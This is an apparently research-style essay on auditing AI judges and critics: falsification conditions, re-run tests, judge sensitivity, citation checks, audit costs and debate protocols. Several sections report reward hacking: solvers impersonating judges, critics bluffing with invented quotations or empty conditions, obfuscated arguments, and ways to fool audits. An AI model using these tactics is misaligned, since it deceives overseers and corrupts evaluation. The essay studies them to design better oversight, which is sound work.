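A judge can give a true reason for a decision and still name a change that wouldn't reverse it. Under US public housing rules, a family can't be admitted if it has net assets over $100,000 or owns a home that is suitable to live in. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* describes a family barred on both grounds. Gemma-4-12B explained the denial by citing the assets and the correct regulation, but did not mention the home. If the family brought its assets under the limit but kept the home, it would be denied again. Selling the home wouldn't help either if its assets stayed above the limit.

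Here, a reason means a set of facts that is enough for a denial by itself and has no smaller part that is also enough. The paper's general rule is that changing the facts an explanation cites can reverse the denial if and only if they include at least one fact from every reason. If some reason contains none of the cited facts, it remains intact however those facts change, and the denial stands. If every reason contains a cited fact, the remaining facts are not enough for a denial, so some change to the cited facts must lead to approval.

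In the housing case, the two reasons are the assets and the home, so an explanation has to cite both. Citing one fact is enough only if all the reasons share it. This was true in one of the study's seven rule systems, where every reason for refusing access to a software project involved the person's role. In the other six, citing one correct reason almost never gave people a way to reverse a denial with several reasons.

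The next table shows how often 20 models' explanations of denials with several reasons cited facts that could reverse the decision.

| Models | Explanations that passed |
|---|---|
| 11 open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters | 23% to 70% |
| Four open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters | 44% to 97% |
| Five frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 92% to 99% |

When four of the open models were also run with more reasoning before answering, their rates rose from 40–77% to 89–99%. But even strong models did worse on denials with more reasons. On denials with four or more reasons, the frontier models averaged 84%, and the weakest of them passed 76% of the time. With more reasoning effort on these denials, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 93%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 76% to 78%.

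Adding one sentence to the prompt, asking for every rule that caused the denial, raised the rates of 14 open models by 14 to 61 percentage points. The explanations also became longer and sometimes cited irrelevant facts. A prompt for falsification conditions could similarly ask for all the changes that would have to happen together.

The test behind these rates is lenient, because an explanation passes if at least one change to the facts it cites would lead to approval, even if the explanation does not suggest that change. In a stricter test, three small models had to say exactly what the person should change. The researchers made those changes and ran the rules again. Only 17% to 21% of the explanations led to approval, although 25% to 34% had cited the right facts.

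The study also tested whether AI judges could spot explanations that would fail. When three judges were asked whether the stated reasons were correct, they gave high ratings to 84% to 89% of the explanations. They rated a working explanation above a failing one only 56% to 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they were asked whether changing the named facts would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna rated the working explanation higher 97% of the time, Gemma-4-31B 92% and Qwen3.8-27B 67%. A developer who uses one model to screen another's falsification conditions should therefore ask whether meeting those conditions would change the outcome, and should first test the screening model on cases with known answers.

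All of these models explained decisions a program had made under written rules, and they usually had access to those rules. An AI judge that states a falsification condition for its own verdict has no such rules to consult. This difference could be large, since the share of Gemma-4-31B's explanations that passed fell from 97% to 58% without the rules.

### Wrong condition or unresponsive judge?

If a judge is re-run with its stated condition met and its verdict doesn't change, it predicted its own behavior wrongly, but it may still have been right that the evidence should change the verdict. Some judges in *Cherry-pick Override* overrode opposing evidence they had listed themselves, and judges that do this could easily ignore evidence they named in a condition.

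Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured how common unresponsive judges are. They describe a good judge by its invariance, the share of irrelevant edits after which it keeps its verdict, and its sensitivity, the share of decisive edits after which it changes its verdict. Neither measure means much alone, because a judge that gives the same verdict on everything has perfect invariance and no sensitivity, and one that changes its verdict after every edit has the reverse.

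The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. The decisive edits broadened a claim, for example by changing "in this basin" to "in all basins", or made it more certain, for example by deleting "may". The irrelevant edits changed the formatting, the tone or the order of the clauses. Three people independently labelled all 478 edits, and the researchers kept an edit only if at least two of them agreed that it had the intended effect.

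Each judge gave a graded score, and the researchers set the cut-offs for turning scores into verdicts so that every judge kept its verdict after at least 90% of the irrelevant edits. At those settings, the seven judges had an average invariance of 0.945 and an average sensitivity of 0.319, meaning that they changed their verdicts after fewer than a third of the edits that should have changed them. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout the least, at 0.093. The judges changed their verdicts more often when an edit widened a claim (38.3%) than when it made a claim more confident (26.2%), and they did so only 21% of the time when it removed a hedge such as "may".

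All seven were small or inexpensive models, so the strongest current models may do much better. The edits were also subtle, and a judge should notice a new table of deaths more easily than a missing "may". Still, these figures show how badly a failed re-run can mislead. Suppose a critic writes 1,000 falsification conditions and 800 of them are right, meaning the evidence they name would make the verdict wrong. Suppose also that judges respond to right conditions as they did to the decisive edits, and to wrong conditions as they did to the irrelevant edits.

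| | Verdict reverses | Verdict stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 800 right conditions | 255 | 545 |
| 200 wrong conditions | 11 | 189 |

Of the 734 conditions that fail the re-run, 545 are right, so a failure lowers the chance that a condition is right only from 80% to 74%. A reversal raises it to 96%. If the judge's sensitivity were 0.9 instead of 0.319, a failure would lower the chance to 30%, so a developer needs to know a judge's sensitivity before throwing out conditions that fail.

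The irrelevant edits help avoid giving the conditions too much credit. If a judge reverses its verdict after 60% of the changes named in its conditions, but also after 50% of the irrelevant edits, most of the reversals after named changes would probably have happened anyway. The comparison works best when the irrelevant edits are about as long as the named changes and appear in the same place, since the judge may react to new text whatever it says.

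Irrelevant edits can't show whether a judge is able to respond to changes at all, so a developer needs some decisive edits that people have checked, like those in Chen and colleagues' experiment. If the judge's verdict doesn't change after these edits either, its failed re-runs are weak evidence about the conditions. If the verdict does change after them, but not after the change named in the judge's own condition, that condition is probably wrong.

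Writing an irrelevant edit takes care. Chen and colleagues first padded some claims with phrases they meant as filler, such as "as is well known". In two-thirds of the first 46 cases, most of the human readers thought the padding had changed how much was being claimed. That was reasonable, because "as is well known" is itself a claim. The researchers eventually dropped two of their five kinds of irrelevant edit because people could not agree on what those edits did.

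Sometimes an edit that should be irrelevant reveals what a verdict depends on. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes a case in which GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A falsification condition based on that explanation might have been "more people in the car's path", and re-running the case with that change might well have reversed the verdict as predicted. But that test would have missed the effect of gender, because it covers only the changes that somebody thought to make.

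## Does the format make verdicts easier to audit?

A verdict is auditable if a third party can determine whether it is right with reasonable effort and without trusting the judge. Bowers and Ludäscher set much the same standard for any AI result. They add that the right evidence depends on who is checking, since a lay user and a professional auditor can't check the same things.

An auditor who receives a structured critique can ask four questions:

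1. Does the evidence pointer lead to a real passage?
2. Does that passage support the verdict?
3. Does the source already contain the evidence that the falsification condition describes?
4. Does the judge reverse its verdict when someone meets the condition?

The fourth question is the re-run test, which takes little human time. It shows what the judge responds to, but the auditor has to rely on the first three questions to determine whether the verdict is right.

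### Finding the passage

If the pointer includes an exact quotation, software can check whether it appears in the source. *The Stability Trap* (2026) reports that AI judges checking whether outputs followed instructions often invented evidence to back a verdict of "compliant". Those verdicts could stay the same from run to run, so asking the judge again would not have exposed the problem. The paper recommends replacing a judge's opinion with an exact text search wherever possible.

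Citation checks become less reliable when they go beyond whether the source exists. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) identifies more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations and tests AI agents that look for them. The best agent reliably caught invented cases but struggled with wrong page references, misquotations and misrepresented content.

Automatic checks can also pass without testing anything. In one of Bowers and Ludäscher's examples, an AI model turns four briefs from a US Supreme Court case into a map of 40 arguments and writes a program to verify the map. The program confirms that every link joins two listed arguments. It also prints a tick for "temporal consistency", but the published code never compares any dates, and it lists two of the briefs in the wrong order. An auditor who read only the ticks would wrongly conclude that the program had checked the dates.

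### Judging whether the passage supports the verdict

AI models are still weak at the second question when the mistake is subtle. In *PremiseCheck*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) assembled 9,267 comments from reviews of 217 scientific papers and used experts' judgments to label whether each comment misstated the paper. One reviewer complained that the researchers had tested a method only on a non-public model, although the paper also reported results with a public one. GPT-5.5 read each paper and scored the comments. It scored a mistaken comment lower than a sound one only 63% to 68% of the time, depending on the field, where guessing would give 50%.

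Song and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 rewrite each comment as a few explicit statements without seeing the paper, and had a much cheaper model check each statement against the paper. This was about as accurate as having GPT-5.5 read everything and cost about half as much. The cheaper model had done no better than chance on whole comments about language-processing papers. A critic that writes explicit, self-contained statements could make the rewriting step unnecessary, but there is no reason in these results to expect much better accuracy.

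Kumar and colleagues had more success with a small model that only tests whether a statement follows from a text. It found 92.7% of the marked errors in answers based on retrieved passages, compared with 91.5% for an AI judge given the same source, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. It performed close to chance on summaries, which paraphrase their source.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 162 people could check facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three news articles about conservation research. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Each person saw the full article, the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant, or an AI-written explanation.

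| What people saw | Time per answer | Judged correctly | Accepted | Wrong answers caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% |

If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, the last column follows from the two before it, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted is (0.30 − share judged correctly + share accepted) / 0.60.

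The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but people with the explanation caught far fewer errors. The model was told to justify each answer, right or wrong, so its role was more like a consultant's than a critic's. People with the three paragraphs worked faster than those with the full article and caught at least as many errors, but they also rejected more correct answers (about 16% compared with 9%, by the same calculation). Answers that drew on several parts of an article were harder to check. People with the full text did best on these, but their lead over the three-paragraph group was not significant.

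*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) reports a similar pattern at Google DeepMind. Raters checked 280 AI-written sentences on which an AI fact-checker had low confidence. Their accuracy was 69.3% without help and 73.3% with the fact-checker's search results and quoted evidence. When raters also saw its reasoning and verdicts, they did better where it was right and worse where it was wrong, with no significant gain overall. Once the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and also seeing the verdict and confidence made them less accurate than raters working alone.

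*Show me the evidence* (2026) also found that people with access to the evidence assessed AI output successfully, whatever explanation came with it. Developers could therefore show auditors the passage first, and the critic's verdict only after the auditors have formed their own view. None of these experiments included a falsification condition.

### Is the reversing evidence already there?

Reviewers of scientific papers often ask for things the paper already contains. In *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students examined reviews of 40 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. They found that the papers already answered 26.4% of the reviewers' questions, and that 15.2% of the weaknesses the reviewers listed were incorrect or relied on a false premise. If those reviewers had written falsification conditions, a search of the papers would have shown that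 many were already met.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, ran such a search on a larger scale, mainly to build checklists that make a paper's outcome depend less on which reviewers it gets. In a small test, 20 people ranked papers with and without a checklist that an AI model had filled in. They put 22% of pairs in the wrong order with the checklist and 48% without it.

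To find out what reviewers get wrong, Liu and colleagues used an AI model to split reviews from the NeurIPS 2021 conference into separate claims. For 101 papers, the model Grok 4.5 then compared the claims with the paper under strict rules:

- To call a criticism refuted, it had to quote at least eight consecutive words from the paper. Software looked for the quotation and downgraded the verdict if it was missing.
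- To uphold a criticism, it had to search for the supposedly missing material under at least three terms and find nothing.
- If it was unsure, it had to answer "unclear".

The checker marked 15.0% of the 7,747 claims as refuted. The rate was 18.2% for concrete claims, which can be settled from the paper itself, and 6.8% for general evaluations such as "the techniques proposed in this paper look incremental", which are harder to refute. The checker upheld 28.9% of all claims. This undercounts sound criticism, because a search can confirm that something is missing but not that a step in a proof is wrong.

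The most serious caveat is that the checker read the published papers, while the reviewers had read the submissions. For example, one reviewer was surprised to find no mention of a paper by de Haan and others, but the published version discusses it, possibly because the authors added the passage in response. Of the 1,164 refuted claims, 89.1% alleged that something was missing. If the authors added the missing material after review in all of those cases, only about 127 refutations would hold for the submissions, or 1.6% of all claims. The true number could be anywhere between 127 and 1,164.

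Liu and colleagues tested the checker on 25 sentences from one paper, each rewritten as a complaint that the paper omitted that point. The checker was supposed to refute each complaint for that paper and uphold it for an unrelated one, and it was right in 48 of 50 cases. This test is easier than the real task, where a paper often contains something related that only partly answers the complaint. The checker can also misjudge whether an accurate quotation refutes the complaint.

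They also found that claims raised by both of a paper's two separate committees were refuted about as often as claims raised by only one, which suggests that counting critics is no substitute for auditing them. The senior reviewers who wrote the decisions were much more likely to repeat an issue if several reviewers had raised it. Whether the paper refuted the issue made no clear difference.

### Reopening a verdict when the source changes

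The de Haan example shows that a verdict applies to one version of a text. *ProofPatch* describes a tool that addresses this problem for mathematics written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof. The computer can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. A person has to judge that, and the judgment can go out of date when someone edits a definition elsewhere.

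For each decision, the tool stores a fingerprint, a short code that changes if the statement or anything it depends on changes:

R(*d*) = H(F(*d*), every pair (*u*, R(*u*)) for *u* in D(*d*))

Here F(*d*) is the fingerprint of the statement *d* alone, D(*d*) is the set of definitions it uses directly, and H is the function that produces the code. Each definition's fingerprint includes the fingerprints of the definitions below it, so a change at any depth affects the statement at the top.

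In the paper's example, a function called "clamp" restricts a number to the range between a lower and an upper limit. Someone changes it from max(lower, min(upper, *x*)) to min(upper, max(lower, *x*)). The two formulas agree unless the lower limit is above the upper one. With limits of 5 and 0 and *x* = 7, the old formula gives 5 and the new one gives 0. Only one line changes and every proof still works, but the tool sends six of the seven stored decisions back for review. Two of the affected theorems never mention "clamp" and depend on it only through another definition.

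Across 229 pairs of consecutive revisions to Lean's mathematics library, the tool reopened 118 of 12,898 simulated decisions. Comparing only the text of each statement would have missed 78 of those and reopened 54 others needlessly, while reopening every decision in an edited file would have meant reviewing all 12,898. Reopened decisions aren't necessarily wrong, because 26 of the theorems stated the same facts as before.

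The tool also looks for evidence that a statement is faulty, such as a counterexample. On one dataset, its strict evidence flagged 43 statements, 95.3% of which were faulty. Across all the data, it flagged 47 of 1,527 statements and caught about 5% of the faulty ones. The evidence did not make an AI judge more accurate. An auditor could still start with those 47 statements, but would need to check the rest as carefully as before.

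Developers could store similar fingerprints with an AI judge's verdict, covering the work, the source, the judge's instructions and the model. The evidence pointer alone would not be enough, because the verdict "unsupported" in the trial example depends on the whole source containing no suitable figures on deaths. A new appendix should therefore prompt a check even if the cited table is unchanged. The falsification condition can save work at this point, since the auditor needs to reopen the verdict only if the appendix contains a mortality comparison.

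*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) recommends also recording how the software handled ties, abstentions and output it could not read, since these choices can make a judge look more reliable than it is. These records are for auditors; a judge should still decide from the source, as Singh's experiment with frozen records showed.

### When can a record support a finding?

An auditor may not be able to answer their question even from an unaltered record. In Janssen's example, one AI agent at a company can read confidential information about a deal and another can send messages to a trading desk. A log shows that the first agent read a file, the second sent a message, and both had permission, but not whether the message contained anything from the file.

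Janssen's criterion applies to yes-or-no findings about specific events. It requires a record to contain typing, which places events in the relevant legal category, and the relation on which the finding depends. Here, the typing is that the file held inside information and that the trading desk was not allowed to have it, and the relation is that the message was derived from the file. Janssen argues that both are necessary but not sufficient, because a record with both can still be false or incomplete.

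The same requirements apply to the pointer in the trial example. The auditor needs to know that hospital admissions do not count as deaths and that the table reports the same trial as the sentence, and a page number alone establishes neither. A structured critique also doesn't meet the stricter standard in *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (2026), which argues that a written rationale is not enough for regulators because they need an exactly reproducible account of how much each precedent contributed to the verdict.

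Janssen's register of claims is a useful example of human-written falsification conditions. It also labels each claim by type, by how much the argument depends on it, and by the strength of its evidence, from A (established) to E (unverified or likely to become outdated).

The register's falsification condition for the central claim is too narrow. The claim is that a finding requires both typing and a relation, and the condition is a finding that a bare log could answer. But a finding that required only one of the two would also refute the claim. Janssen's first example, whether protected data left a controlled environment, seems to be such a case, because the report lists only typing as the missing information. Janssen could reply that crossing a boundary is itself a relation, but the condition should still have covered findings that require only one. The register did make the problem easy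 to find, since a reader can compare the claim with its condition without knowing any EU law.

The report also sets out an experiment that Janssen had not run by July 2026. Three panels of experts would examine the same cases, one using a plain log, another a log that also shows where information came from, and the third a record with both typing and relations. The experiment would measure how many findings each panel got right, how long it took, and how often it answered "cannot determine". Researchers could test structured critiques the same way by giving one panel only verdicts, another verdicts with pointers, and a third the full format.

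### What an audit costs

Suppose a critic issues 1,000 verdicts and 100 are wrong (the numbers in this example are invented). Judging a case from scratch takes 20 minutes and catches every wrong verdict. Checking the pointer and the falsification condition takes three minutes per case and catches 40 of the 100.

| Audit | Hours | Wrong verdicts found | Wrong verdicts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-judge all 1,000 | 333 | 100 | 0 |
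| Check all pointers and conditions | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| Re-judge 150 chosen at random | 50 | 15 | 85 |

The quick check finds far more errors per hour, but it misses 60 wrong verdicts. With 100 hours, the auditor could run the quick check on every verdict and then re-judge 150 of the 960 that passed. That would find about nine more errors, for a total of 49, compared with 30 from spending all 100 hours re-judging verdicts at random. The auditor could also estimate from the sample of 150 that about 6% of the verdicts that passed are wrong.

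The quick check takes 15% as long as re-judging, so it has to reveal more than 15% of the errors to be the better use of an hour.

The 20-minute figure is plausible. Ryu and colleagues' annotators spent 244 hours on 657 review points, or about 22 minutes per point, but three people shared that time, and it included rating the premises behind many of the points. The three-minute figure is more doubtful. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, seeing selected paragraphs instead of the whole article cut checking time by only 28%, though the reduction would probably be larger for a long report.

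The two parts of the quick check may also take very different amounts of time. An auditor can open a cited table in seconds, but confirming that a long report contains no mortality comparison could take almost as long as judging the case from scratch, unless software does the searching.

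## How could a critic game the requirement?

An auditor who checks only pointers and conditions relies on the critic to write useful ones, but a critic can write ones that software accepts and that give the auditor nothing useful. No study seems to have measured how often AI critics do this in structured critiques, but several have recorded what models learn to do when training rewards them for persuading a judge.

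### Five ways to comply in form only

The examples below all accompany the verdict "unsupported" on the sentence "the trial cut deaths by 20%".

| Empty compliance | Example |
|---|---|
| The condition restates the verdict | "Evidence that supports the sentence" |
| The condition is so extreme that it can never occur | "Fifty independent trials, each showing a reduction of exactly 20%" |
| Nobody can afford to check the condition | "The original patient files at all 60 hospitals show a fifth fewer deaths" |
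| The condition names a side issue | "The trial enrolled 4,000 patients, not 400" |
| The quotation is real but has no bearing on the verdict | "'We followed patients for five years' (page 3)" |

A developer can catch some restatements by showing the condition alone to a second model and asking what it would search for. "Evidence that supports the sentence" gives the model nothing specific to look for. A slightly longer restatement, such as "a comparison that adequately establishes the reduction", would pass this test because the model could search for a comparison. But the critic could still reject any comparison as inadequate.

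If a critic states an extreme condition, re-running it with much weaker evidence than the condition requires, such as one good trial, can expose this when the verdict changes. But a critic that rarely responds to evidence will keep its verdict, which makes the extreme condition look accurate.

A checking budget deals with conditions that are impractical to check, if the software treats any condition over the budget as missing. But some honest verdicts depend on evidence that would exceed the budget. If only hospital files could settle the matter, for example, the budget gives the critic a reason to name a condition that is easier to check but less relevant.

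To catch conditions about side issues, the developer can ask a second model whether meeting the condition would make the verdict wrong. One of the three judges in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* was poor at this, even though written rules settled those cases. A re-run test doesn't help much, because a judge that favors large trials might well reverse its verdict when told that the trial had 4,000 patients.

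An irrelevant quotation is easier to spot if the reader sees it without the verdict and has to say what it shows about deaths. This check fails when the passage seems relevant out of context, as the Russian spy's remark about disturbances did. Having someone else search the source for a better passage is more reliable, but it requires a second search.

### Gaming or inability?

An empty condition doesn't prove that the critic was gaming the requirement. The models that Mayne and colleagues tested named far larger changes than necessary even with no incentive to do so, and GPT-4 wrote poor questions about its own wrong answers.

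Inability and gaming need different remedies. A critic that can't write a good condition needs more information, a stronger model or permission to say that it doesn't know, while one that has learned that empty conditions earn reward needs a different reward. Neither case requires the model to intend anything, since reinforcement learning strengthens whatever kind of text has earned reward.

One way to tell a critic that is gaming the requirement from one that is just weak is to ask it, in a fresh context where nothing depends on the answer, what evidence would reverse its verdict. If it names good evidence there, it could have done so the first time. Another way is to check the direction of its errors. A weak critic should sometimes accept bad work and sometimes reject good work, while a gaming critic mostly makes the errors that earn reward.

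Comparing versions of the critic from different stages of training can also help. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a critic whose reward rose whenever the judge rejected a solution. The critic often conceded that a solution was correct early in training, but rarely did by the end. It could probably still recognize correct solutions, because the same model learned to classify solutions accurately when the researchers rewarded it for that instead.

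Critics given two different prompts behaved the same way after training. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and criticise only material flaws, and the other told it to present the strongest case against every solution. A prompt that asks for honest falsification conditions would probably have just as little effect on a critic whose reward depends on winning.

### What models learn when a judge sets their reward

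In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics problems and rewarded them according to how strongly a judge believed their answers. The judge saw the problem and the model's solution but not the correct answer. The table shows how a half-billion-parameter model did on 200 new problems before training and after 150 steps.

| Judge | Solutions the judge accepted (before / after) | Solutions that were correct (before / after) |
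|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% / 100% | 33% / 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% / 100% | 33% / 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% / 91% | 33% / 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% / 58% | 33% / 33% |

Larger judges from the same family did better, but even the largest Qwen judge came to accept about 47% of this model's wrong answers during training, up from 16%. Size was not the only factor, since an OLMo judge with 7 billion parameters did much worse than the Qwen judge of the same size.

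Wang also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. This raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by about five points, while no judge's reward produced a clear gain. The correctness reward didn't clearly help the smaller model in the table, so the falls in that table are stronger evidence about the judges than the flat result in its last row.

The largest Qwen judge accepted a solution in which three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures and the model gives the total as 31. Every step before the final sum is correct, but redoing that sum gives 41, which would have shown that the answer was wrong. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) likewise found that a judge's verdict is an unreliable guide to whether a solution is correct when the judge has no answer key.

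Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic prevents this. A model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether each final answer was right. The solver received the share of votes in its favour as its reward. In the debate version, the solver model also played a critic, which could write an objection before the vote and received the share of votes against the solver.

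Without the critic, the solver learned to add comments that impersonated the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained these comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and accuracy fell while the reward kept rising.

With the critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed close to that level. The best result without a critic was 72.6%, and a reward based on the correct answers gave 77.3%. The stability is more useful than the gain of about two points at the peak, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

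The critic often pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but it also learned to quibble over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to 50 words, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem.

Software that checks evidence pointers would catch the invented quotations but not the quibbles, since a critic can quote an ambiguous phrase exactly. The weakened judge did better when the solver could reply to the critic, and the solver's accuracy nearly matched its accuracy with the normal judge and no reply.

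In a test without a critic, the researchers also tried to prevent gaming by making the solver set out its work in numbered steps of limited length. Accuracy peaked lower than with free-form solutions and then fell quickly. This shows that a structured format can fail to protect a judge, but it is only indirect evidence about structured critiques, because the format applied to the solver and had no field for falsification conditions.

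Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 with a smaller open model and easier problems. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In one version, the critic first said that the solution appeared correct, then called it wrong in the final speech, when the solver could no longer reply. Requiring the critic to commit to its verdict and falsification condition in the first speech would prevent that tactic.

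Kenton and colleagues think the two results differ partly because of the models and problems used. Wells and colleagues limited their model's reasoning to leave room for improvement, because it could already solve most of the problems.

It is also unclear whether the critic has to learn alongside the solver. In *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues imitated training by generating many attempts and keeping those the judge rated highest. Extra rounds of debate made the judge harder to exploit, but a fixed critic worked about as well as one that also improved. But in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, fixed critics did no better than no critic. The tasks and methods differed too much to say which result is more general. A fixed critic would be convenient for developers because it can't learn to write emptier conditions.

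### Objections whose flaw nobody can locate

A critic can also give a relevant condition and accurate pointers but make the argument too long to check. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in 2020 and called such arguments obfuscated. They had been studying debates between people. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* explains that if nobody can give human experts an incentive to help non-experts find the right answer, training very capable AI systems to do so will probably also be difficult.

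In an obfuscated argument, a debater divides a false claim into many small claims that each look plausible. At least one of them is wrong, but neither side knows which. The opponent may be sure that the original claim is false and still lose, because the judge expects to be shown the mistake.

Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime. The debater divides the possible factors into a million blocks and claims, for each block, that it contains no factor. An opponent can run a quick test that proves the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. At least one of the million claims is therefore false, but finding it would mean finding a factor, which is far harder than running the test.

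This opponent has a test that anyone can repeat, but an honest critic of a long policy report may have nothing comparable. It might have good reasons from outside the report to think that the conclusion is wrong, even though every paragraph it checks looks sound. If the format requires the critic to point to the faulty passage, it has to stay silent or point to a passage that may be fine.

A critic can also hide an error in its objection to sound work by making the objection long. Suppose it rejects a correct proof with a 60-step objection that has one faulty step, and gives every step its own pointer and falsification condition. An auditor who has time to check only three steps, chosen at random, has a 5% chance of checking the faulty one. Limiting the length of objections helps, but Kenton and colleagues warn that their word limits also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly.

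Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the mistake:

1. The prover divides its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover chooses one of those claims and says whether the estimate is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach a question that a human judge can answer.

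In the example, the estimator could say that each of the million blocks has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a factor. The prover can't show that any of these estimates is too high or too low, because it doesn't know where the factors are either. The estimates add up to one expected factor across all the blocks, so the estimator can dispute the claim that there are no factors without having to locate one.

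The proposal assumes that the human judge answers the small questions correctly and that the estimator has computing power comparable to the prover's. Its most demanding assumption is stability, meaning that the conclusion must not depend on tiny differences in the estimates.

The argument about blocks is unstable. If the estimator changed each chance from one in a million to one in 100 million, the expected number of factors would fall from 1 to 0.01, and the original claim would look almost certain. No judge could tell which estimate is better for a single block. So even if the number were prime, an honest prover couldn't establish it with this argument and would need a more stable one. Some true claims may have no stable argument that anyone can find.

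In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained AI agents under these rules on questions with checkable answers about long texts. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory but present the outcome as a case of misaligned incentives. The theory describes what the best players would do, but training may not produce such players.

### How often would somebody have to check?

If a critic isn't penalized for empty conditions, it has little reason to write better ones. Random audits can change that. The following calculation illustrates this with invented numbers, where one unit is the reward for one accepted verdict.

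Suppose that testing a condition carefully before submitting it costs the critic *c* = 0.3, for example in extra computation. An untested condition fails an audit with probability *f* = 0.6, a tested one always passes, and a failure brings a penalty of *F* = 5. If the auditor checks a randomly chosen share *a* of all conditions, an untested condition costs the critic *a* × *f* × *F* on average. Testing pays when this is more than *c*:

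*a* > *c* / (*f* × *F*) = 0.3 / (0.6 × 5) = 10%

With 1,000 untested conditions and an audit rate of 10%, the auditor would check 100 and fail 60. The penalties would total 300, the same as the cost of testing all 1,000.

In practice, tested conditions will sometimes fail too. If they fail with probability *g*, testing reduces the chance of failure by only *f* − *g*, and the threshold becomes *c* / ((*f* − *g*) × *F*). With *g* = 0.2, it rises from 10% to 15%. If a critic can't write better conditions however hard it tries, *g* equals *f* and no audit rate will help. The critic is then penalized for inability and may learn to give fewer verdicts.

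The critic also influences *f* through its choice of condition. A condition never fails if it is too expensive for anyone to check, or so extreme that the evidence for it can't exist. If such conditions lowered *f* to 0.05, the threshold would be 120%, so even checking every condition would not make care worthwhile. The auditor must therefore count a condition as failed when it is impractical to check or demands far too much, although this will also penalise some honest critics.

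Raising the penalty to *F* = 50 would lower the threshold to 1% without more audits. But only about six in every 1,000 untested conditions would then bring a penalty, which gives a training algorithm little to learn from. One mistaken failure would also cancel the reward from 50 accepted verdicts, so the critic would have good reason to avoid difficult cases.

The penalty also has to affect the critic's behaviour. A model that no longer learns after release will not respond to penalties unless the developer uses them to train the next version. The developer could instead mention the penalty in the critic's prompt, but this may distort the verdicts.

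Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, had three open models judge whether 1,520 AI-written responses were safe. The prompts differed only in a short statement of how the scores would affect the models that wrote the responses. In one version, low scores would lead to retraining, and in another, to permanent shutdown. In a third, high scores would lead to release to millions of people.

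The judges mostly became more lenient, even in the third version, where the researchers had expected them to be stricter. The largest effect was on subtly harmful responses. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 labeled 33.1% of one set unsafe with the neutral prompt, but only 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to wide release.

The average effect was much smaller, and the paper is inconsistent about its size. It reports average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points for each combination of judge and wording on two safety datasets, but its detailed results for those datasets average 0.3 to 2.6 points. Of the 72 comparisons behind those averages, 46 moved towards leniency, 16 towards strictness and 10 didn't change.

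Gupta and colleagues also searched the DeepSeek-R1 judge's reasoning for any mention of the consequences and report none in 4,560 judgments. This result is doubtful because the search terms included ordinary words such as "production" and "consequence", which a model discussing dangerous chemicals would probably use sometimes. The program may have missed matching text.

The experiment concerned consequences for the model under review, so it doesn't show how a judge would react to a penalty on itself. It is still a reason to apply penalties through training instead of stating them in the prompt. An auditor who reads a falsification condition can't tell that a sentence in the prompt softened the verdict.

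### An auditor who can be fooled

The 10% threshold also assumes that the auditor notices every failure. If the auditor notices only half of them, the threshold doubles to 20%.

A worse problem arises when the critic can make bad conditions look good. Suppose that the critic loses 0.1 by polishing an untested condition, and that polishing lowers the condition's chance of failing an audit from 60% to 10%. At an audit rate of 10%, the critic loses 0.15 per polished condition (0.1 plus an average penalty of 0.05), half of what it loses by testing. The critic does better by testing only when the audit rate exceeds 40%. If polished conditions fail only 4% of the time, it never does better by testing, even when the auditor checks everything.

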